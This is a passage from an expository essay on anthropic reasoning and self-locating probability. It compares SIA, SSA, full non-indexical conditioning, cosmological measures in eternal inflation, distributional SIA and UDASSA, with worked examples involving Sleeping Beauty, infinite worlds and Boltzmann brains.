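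Under a universal prior, however, the maximum largely determines the conclusion, because a reasoner will be almost certain of living in one of the largest worlds it permits. Suppose that populations with $k$ binary digits have a combined prior weight proportional to $1/k^2$, and that we exclude any with more than 100 digits. SIA then puts about half its weight on populations with exactly 100 digits and about 99% on those with 94 or more. If we allow 200 digits instead, the weight moves to populations with close to 200 digits.

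Limiting the stakes avoids excluding any world. Suppose only Beauty's first $L$ wakings pay out. Her bets then give the world with $n$ wakings a weight of $p_n \min(n, L)$, and the total weight is finite for every proper prior. If $p_n$ is proportional to $1/n^2$, her betting odds correspond to these probabilities of a single waking.

| Wakings that pay out | Probability implied by her bets |
|---|---|
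| The first only | 0.61 |
| The first 100 | 0.16 |
| The first million | 0.065 |
| All of them | 0 |

The first row matches SSA, and the odds move towards the SIA limit as more wakings count. Anyone whose interests really are limited in this way gets definite odds to bet at, but those odds depend on the payoffs as much as on the evidence. Two people with the same information but different limits would bet at different odds, so the odds are hard to regard as the probability that there is only one waking.

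That may be a reason to do without such probabilities. Before she falls asleep, Beauty can choose a policy for all her wakings, using only the chances of each hypothesis and what she would earn if it were true. This gives the right answer for the series of bets, since one policy earns more than ten times as much as the other for every $N$. But it gives no answer to a bet on whether $n$ is even in the experiment with $3^n$ wakings. As a contributor to that discussion points out, the odds to commit to beforehand are also undefined, because both sides of the bet have infinite expected winnings, so leaving out such probabilities turns the problem into one of unbounded utility.

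### Someone with your memories

Neal keeps the probabilities but changes the evidence. Under full non-indexical conditioning, you condition on everything you remember, but only as the fact that someone in the world has those memories. If each of $n$ observers independently has a tiny chance $q$ of having exactly your memories, the probability that at least one does is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

For moderate $n$ this is close to $nq$, which is proportional to $n$ like SIA's weight, so Neal gets the SIA answers to the usual puzzles. But a probability can't exceed 1, so the total is finite under any proper prior. Suppose a hypothesis says there are $2^k$ observers with probability $2^{-k}$, and let $q$ be $2^{-100}$. This hypothesis has an infinite total under SIA, but the probability that someone in it has your memories is only about $100q$, or 100 times the probability in a world with a single observer.

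A different problem appears in worlds so large that several people have your memories. If two such people each toss a coin, the probability that at least one sees heads is 3/4, and the probability that at least one sees tails is also 3/4. These sum to 3/2. With more copies, both probabilities approach 1, and the toss no longer gives any evidence about which theory is true. Neal therefore restricts the method to theories in which exact duplicates are unlikely, which caps the population somewhat below $1/q$. This cap is less arbitrary than one chosen by hand, but it still excludes some worlds to which a universal prior gives weight.

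### A single stream of observations

The divergence comes from multiplying a universal prior by the number of observers. Solomonoff's theory doesn't require this step, because his prior $M$ gives weight to single streams of observations. If a program simulates a world with a trillion people and prints what one of them sees, $x$, it contributes its weight to $M(x)$ once. The total never exceeds 1, however many people the simulated worlds contain.

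To print one person's observations, a program has to locate that person in the simulated world, and the instructions for this add digits to the program. UDASSA, a proposal for assigning probabilities to observers, builds on this added length. A program that uses its coin flips to pick one of the world's $N$ observers at random contributes the weight of the world multiplied by the share of its observers who see $x$, which is the SSA formula. A program that specifies the 60 billionth person directly needs the same number of extra digits whether the final population is 200 billion or 200 trillion, so it doesn't favour the smaller total and agrees with SIA on this question. $M$ contains programs of both kinds, and which kind dominates depends on their lengths.

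$M$ gives probabilities for the next observation, so it bears on how many observers exist only if the answer will eventually show up in the data.

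## Probability among infinitely many observers

The totals in the previous section were infinite because a finite world could be any size. A single world can also contain infinitely many observers, and some cosmological theories imply that ours does. Suppose infinitely many people in such a world wake up in red rooms and infinitely many in blue ones. The share who see red is then infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined even for someone who knows everything about the world except which person they are.

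As with the even numbers, the limiting share of people in red rooms depends on the order in which we list the people. Listing them in the repeating pattern red, blue gives a share of 1/2, while listing the same people in the repeating pattern red, red, blue gives 2/3.

We cannot avoid lists by requiring that the probabilities stay the same however the people are rearranged, as Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) show in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*. If everyone is arranged in a line with no beginning or end, so that every third person has a red room, then exactly one of three things is true: you have a red room, the next person has one, or the person after that has one. If rearranging people makes no difference, these are equally probable, so your room is red with probability 1/3. But the same people can be rearranged so that every fourth person has a red room, and the same argument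 then gives 1/4. Giving up countable additivity doesn't help, because the argument only requires adding three or four probabilities. The requirement can be met only if the infinite world has probability zero, which Dorr and Arntzenius take as a decisive reason to reject the requirement.

Refusing to give any probabilities in infinite worlds would also undermine ordinary evidence. One could argue that life must arise somewhere in an infinite universe, however improbable it is, so our existence is no evidence about how easily life arises. *Anthropics in infinite universes*, an online essay, points out that the same reasoning would apply to gravity. Even in an infinite universe without gravity, some observers would see things fall by chance, so seeing things fall would be no evidence that gravity exists. Neal avoids this problem only by setting aside theories in which exact duplicates are likely,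 which Dorr and Arntzenius call "patently unreasonable".

### Conditions with infinite weight

*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2025) formulates these questions in standard probability theory. An experiment places identical observers in a random selection of numbered cells. Someone outside knows the probability that each cell is occupied, while an observer inside also wants a probability for the number on their own cell. Barlow connects the two perspectives with a principle of equivalent information. If you learn that you are in cell 7, you should assign the experiment's outcomes the same probabilities as an outsider would after phoning cell 7 and getting an answer.

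"I am in cell 7" differs from "cell 7 is occupied" because you are in exactly one cell, but many cells can be occupied at once. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, where the cells are days, the Monday waking happens with probability 1 and the Tuesday waking with probability 1/2. These add up to 3/2, the expected number of wakings, and dividing by this total gives Monday probability 2/3 and Tuesday 1/3. Heads has probability 1/2 given Monday and zero given Tuesday, so its overall probability is 1/3. Barlow proves that, under mild conditions, this is the only answer that combines equivalent information with indifference between the occupied cells.

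With infinitely many cells, Barlow's arguments carry over only if the expected number of observers is finite. Suppose each cell has an even chance of being occupied. Then "I am in one of cells 1 to 10" has weight 5, but "I am in some cell" has infinite weight. These weights form a Rényi space, so we can condition on any finite group of cells but not on the set of all cells. To say something about all the observers together, we have to take larger and larger finite groups, and the answer can depend on how the groups grow.

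### Expanding spheres

*Anthropics in infinite universes* proposes letting the group grow by distance. Let $N_r(Y)$ be the number of observers within distance $r$ of some chosen place who observe $Y$. Then

$$P(X\mid Y)=\lim_{r\to\infty}\frac{N_r(X\text{ and }Y)}{N_r(Y)},$$

provided that the limit exists and is the same for every starting place.

Dorr and Arntzenius give a case where this works well. Black and white houses cover an endless plain in a chessboard pattern, and each house has one person locked inside who has never seen it from the outside. A circle with a radius of 1,000 houses contains about 3.1 million houses in 2,000 rows. The colours alternate along each row, so each row has at most one extra house of either colour, and the share of black houses in the circle is within 0.0004 of 1/2. The share gets closer to 1/2 as the circle grows, wherever we centre it.

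The limit does not always exist. Suppose people live evenly spaced along an endless road, with blue rooms between 1 and 10 km from a wall, red rooms from 10 to 100 km, blue again from 100 to 1,000 km, and so on. Each band is ten times as long as the one before, so it holds more people than all the earlier bands combined. As we widen the stretch, the share of red rooms keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11.

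The condition on the starting place fails when the population grows exponentially with distance. Suppose the number of people per kilometre doubles with every kilometre from the wall, in both directions, and that the rooms are red to the east and blue to the west. Half the rooms are red in any stretch centred on the wall. Moving the centre one kilometre east adds a kilometre at the eastern end, which roughly doubles the number of red rooms, and removes one at the western end, which roughly halves the number of blue ones. The limiting fraction of red rooms is then 4/5 instead of 1/2. The shift has such a large effect because most of the people live near the ends of the stretch, just as most of the die rows were at the maximum length.

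Dorr and Arntzenius defend giving distance this role, even though a different ordering of the same people can produce any share we like. On the chessboard, they argue, an ordering with a limit other than 1/2 has to jump back and forth across the plain over ever longer distances. Spheres are much simpler, and they think a reasonable prior should favour simplicity here as it does elsewhere. One could invent a notion of distance that makes the jumping ordering simpler than the spheres, but they reply that the distance that matters in physics has a better claim to this role than one invented for the purpose.

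The definition needs a notion of distance, and relativity has no suitable one. The closest analogue of a sphere in space-time is a region bounded by hyperboloids, which is infinite in extent and generally contains infinitely many observers. *Anthropics in infinite universes* acknowledges that radius has no meaning in relativistic space-time, and treats different definitions of probability as different questions.

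The disagreement about this method is partly over its name. The essay calls such questions "SIA-limit questions" because they compare numbers of observers. According to *SIA becomes SSA in the multiverse*, an infinite universe only lets us compare the concentrations of observers in different regions, which is SSA. But the two assumptions agree about who you are likely to be within a single world, and differ only when we compare worlds. If one world has twice as many people per unit volume as another, comparing the numbers in equal spheres doubles the denser world's odds, as SIA would, while comparing shares does not. The difference may matter little in practice, since Barlow finds that the two sides' inferences differ only slightly in a system with many observers and many independent parts, and says that multiverse models typically meet those conditions.

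### When several methods are equally simple

For finite populations, Dorr and Arntzenius defend a version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA). On their version, the prior probability that you have some property, given a description of the world, should equal the expected share of all observers' lifetimes that belongs to observers with that property. They reject a built-in preference for large populations. If the universe were finite, such a preference would make us confident, before we had looked for any intelligent life, that it evolves easily.

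In an infinite world, the shares have to come from something else, a rule called a cosmological measure. It gives every property a share between 0 and 1, and the shares of mutually exclusive properties add together. Expanding spheres provide one such measure, but other methods are sometimes about as simple and give different answers.

One of their examples is a road with a wall across it. Houses are 100 metres apart west of the wall and 10 km apart east of it. If we count outward from the wall, covering equal distances on both sides, 100 of every 101 houses are in the west. If we instead count the same number of houses on each side, half are in the west.

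In another example, black, grey and white houses cover a half-plane that ends at a straight cliff, and they get smaller and closer together towards the edge. Halfway between each black house and the cliff is a grey house, and halfway between that grey house and the cliff is a white one. A third of the houses on a line running straight towards the cliff are black, since the colours come in threes. On a line parallel to the cliff, the grey and white houses are matched with black houses in sparser rows further back, so black houses are twice as common as grey ones, grey are twice as common as white, and 4/7 of the houses are black.

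Dorr and Arntzenius recommend averaging. If $\mu_i(F)$ is the share that measure $i$ gives to property $F$, then in a sufficiently detailed world $H$,

$$P(\text{I am }F\mid H)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(F),$$

where the weights $w_i$ sum to one and are generally larger for simpler measures. With equal weights, the probability of living in the west is 0.75, and the probability of having a black house is 0.45. They think it would be too dogmatic to pick one method, since small changes to the cliff example can push the two answers as close to 0 and 1 as we like. Someone who had picked one of them would then have to treat an ordinary discovery about the colour of their house as overwhelming evidence against the whole description of the world.

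The average has the form of a Bayesian mixture with measures as the hypotheses. No total is infinite, since the weights sum to one, and evidence shifts the weights in the usual way. But nobody has a formula for the weights. Dorr and Arntzenius admit that simplicity can't be the only criterion, because a measure that counts rocks as observers might be very simple. Their proposal provides a way to state the remaining uncertainty as a finite mixture of answers, but doesn't remove that uncertainty.

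### Cut-offs in eternal inflation

Cosmologists face the same difficulty in the theory of inflation, according to which the part of space we can see once expanded exponentially. In many models, this expansion always continues somewhere. Pockets of ordinary space keep forming, but the inflating region around them grows too fast for them to fill it. Infinitely many of these pockets can support life, and each of those typically contains infinitely many observers.

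Physicists usually get probabilities by counting everything up to some cut-off and then letting the cut-off grow. Dorr and Arntzenius describe several ways of counting.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Proper time | Everything up to a given time on clocks that set out from a finite starting region |
| Scale factor | Everything until space has stretched by a given factor |
| Causal diamond | Everything that a signal from an early point on one path could reach, and that could still signal to a late point on it |
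| Pocket-based | Each type of pocket separately, with further weights to combine the types |

A toy model shows how two of these can disagree. Suppose every pocket produces one observer a billion years after it forms and another after 14 billion years, and the number of pockets doubles every billion years. If we count only the observers produced by time T, we include the young observer in every pocket that is at least one billion years old, but the old observer only in pockets that are at least 14 billion years old. Thirteen doublings separate the two groups, so there are 8,192 young observers for each old one. Moving T later doesn't change this ratio, so the probability of being an old observer stays at about 1 in 8,193. If we count pocket by pocket, the probability is 1/2.

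In real models the number of pockets grows much faster, and the proper-time measure gives absurd results. It makes almost all observers "Boltzmann babies", which form by chance in the intense heat just after a pocket appears and burn up almost at once. We measure the background radiation of space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but this measure makes a hotter reading far more probable. Even given everything we have observed so far, it predicts that we are about to be exposed to intense heat.

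Some pocket-based measures err in the other direction. A finite piece of a pocket's beginning, followed forward in time, produces a limited number of ordinary observers while its stars last. Afterwards, random fluctuations in the cold, empty space keep producing short-lived "Boltzmann brains" without limit, so almost all observers are Boltzmann brains. Dorr and Arntzenius note that some interpretations of quantum theory may not allow these brains to form, whereas the problem with proper time depends much less on the interpretation.

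The cosmologist Max Tegmark calls the choice of measure the greatest crisis in physics today, and Paul Steinhardt argues that it leaves inflation without firm predictions. Dorr and Arntzenius disagree that the need to choose a measure counts against the theory. Suppose two measures have weight 1/2 each, and that our observations have probability $10^{-2}$ under one and $10^{-20}$ under the other. The theory's marginal likelihood is then about 0.005, half of what the better measure alone would give. After the observations, the better measure has almost all the weight and determines nearly all the predictions. In their view, evidence would count strongly against an infinite world only if every simple measure made that evidence extremely improbable, and nobody has found this to be true of eternal inflation.

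This seems right, but it gives physicists a lot of freedom, because if one measure fails, they can look for another that fits the data. The prior weights should penalise measures tailored to the data, but without agreed weights it is hard to tell how large the penalty should be.

Tegmark has also written that nature "subscribes to" some correct measure, which experiments could reveal. Dorr and Arntzenius see no reason to believe that there is one. If we say that a measure has turned out to be correct, we mean that it fits what we have seen much better than its rivals do. A Boltzmann brain in the same universe, with its own odd experiences, could truthfully say the same about a different measure. The weights then describe our uncertainty about where we are, and there is no further fact about the universe to discover.

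### Giving observers unequal weights

Another approach gives each observer a weight from the start. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, writes the probability of being a particular observer σ at a particular moment as

$$P(\sigma)=\frac{P(w_\sigma)\,\mu(\sigma)}{E},$$

where $w_\sigma$ is the world that contains σ, $\mu(\sigma)$ is the weight of σ, and $E$ is the expected total weight of all observers. SIA gives every observer weight 1. SSA gives each a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of observers in that world's reference class. In an infinite world, the SIA weights sum to infinity, and the SSA weights would all be zero. To give every observer in an infinite world some weight and still have a finite total, we have to treat them unequally.

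Distributional SIA does this while keeping SIA's preference for larger populations. Each world comes with its own probability distribution over the types of observer you could be, with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ that sum to one. The rule divides the world's prior by the sum of their squares:

$$\text{new weight}=\frac{P(w)}{q_1^2+q_2^2+q_3^2+\dots}.$$

If there are n equally weighted types, each $q_i$ is 1/n and the sum of squares is $n\times 1/n^2=1/n$. Dividing the prior by this sum multiplies it by n, as ordinary SIA does. With unequal weights, the multiplier can be finite even for infinitely many types. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the squares sum to 1/3, so the world counts as if it had three equally weighted observers.

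In an infinite version of Sleeping Beauty, there are infinitely many galaxies with two rooms each. If a single coin toss lands heads, a copy of Beauty wakes in room 1 of every galaxy. If it lands tails, copies wake in both rooms. Counting gives infinitely many copies either way. But if we use the room number as the type, heads has one type with weight 1, and tails has two types with weight 1/2 each. The factors for heads and tails are 1 and 2, so the probability of heads is 1/3, as in the original problem.

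This answer depends on grouping the rooms by galaxy. Suppose that after tails, one galaxy in ten still has a copy only in room 1. If we pick a galaxy first and then a copy within it, room 1 has weight 0.55 and the probability of heads is 0.336. If we instead give every copy within a large sphere equal weight, room 1 has weight 10/19 and the probability is 0.334. Comparing the average number of copies per galaxy, 1 for heads and 1.9 for tails, gives 0.345. These figures are close only because the irregularity is small.

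The result can also depend on whether we reweight the worlds before or after updating on the evidence. Suppose worlds A and B are equally probable to begin with. A has one observer with weight 1/2 who sees red and two with weight 1/4 each who see blue. B has a single observer, who sees blue. You see blue. If we reweight first, A gets a factor of 8/3, because its squared observer weights sum to 3/8. Half of A's observer weight is on blue, so updating leaves 4/3 for A against 1 for B, and A has probability 4/7. If we update first, A keeps half its prior. Its two remaining observers now have weight 1/2 each, which gives a factor of 2, and A has probability 1/2. Ordinary SIA gives A probability 2/3 in either order.

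Distributional SIA still fails to give an answer in some cases, because it guarantees a finite factor for each world but not a finite sum over worlds. With equal weights it is the same as ordinary SIA, so the total is infinite if, as in Ross's example, there are $2^k$ observers with probability $2^{-k}$ for each $k$.

We can make the sum finite by requiring every world to have at least one type with probability ε or more. The sum of squares is then at least $\varepsilon^2$, so no factor exceeds $1/\varepsilon^2$. To meet the requirement, we raise one observer's probability to ε in each world where it is lower, and shrink the others in proportion. The world with two observers has a probability of about 0.08 when ε = 0.01 and about 0.05 when ε = 0.001. This probability goes to zero as ε does. The answer depends on ε, as it did on the limits we placed on the number of Beauty's wakings.

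### Weights from programs

UDASSA weights each observer by the programs that print that observer's experience. These weights sum to at most one, even if every world is infinite.

Suppose that an infinite world has one observer in each of the rooms 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the program specifies the room in the doubling code from earlier, which turns a number with b binary digits into 2b + 2 digits. Specifying room 1 adds four digits to the program, so that room has weight 1/16. Specifying room 2, which is 10 in binary, adds six, so that room has weight 1/64. The weights of all the rooms sum to 1/8. In a finite world with only the first 1,048,575 rooms, they sum to almost the same amount. If a coin toss decided which world existed, an observer would give the infinite one a probability of about 0.5000002, whereas SIA would give it a probability of 1.

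But the observers no longer count equally, even if their experiences are identical. The person in room 1 gets half of the infinite world's weight, 275 billion times as much as the person in room 1,000,000. It is hard to see why a shorter room number should make someone more likely to be you.

Suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2 and can't tell the wakings apart. The doubling code makes room 1 four times as probable, so at each waking you would accept a bet that wins \$20 in room 1 and loses \$60 in room 2, because 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4. Yet every time the experiment runs, your two wakings together lose \$40. Some defenders say that the weights describe how much you care about each observer, not how likely you are to be one of them. This avoids the claim about probability, but caring less about people because their room numbers have longer codes is no easier to defend.

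The weights also depend on the machine. A machine with the codes for rooms 1 and 2 exchanged would favour room 2 by the same factor of four. In ordinary prediction, data from a computable source gradually reduce the effect of the choice of machine. Here the data are identical in both wakings, so no observation can correct the odds until the experiences diverge.

It is also unclear how to apply UDASSA to real observers, because nobody knows which programs are shortest. Real observers don't have room numbers, so a program might locate someone by their position in space and time, by the large sign next to them, or by sampling at random from everyone alive. These methods give quite different weights. The program also need not have separate parts for the world and the location. If we admit this ignorance and spread our probability evenly over the observers, we are treating them equally again,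 and equal weights have no finite total in an infinite world. UDASSA does solve the problem of the infinite total, which is an advantage over SIA. So far, though, it gives definite answers only after someone has guessed how the shortest program locates people, and the answers depend mostly on that guess.

Supporters of this approach hope that Boltzmann brains, lost in endless empty space, will be so hard to locate that they have almost no weight. Suppose that ordinary observers occupy the positions with up to 100 binary digits and the brains occupy all the later ones. With the doubling code, the brains together have a share of only $2^{-100}$. But a universal machine also allows more efficient codes, under which the numbers with $k$ digits have a combined weight of at least a constant times $1/k^2$. The positions with more than 100 digits then have a total weight of at least about that constant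 divided by 100, which is too large to rule out the brains just because they are hard to locate. The main reason to think we aren't Boltzmann brains is that so few of them would have experiences like ours.
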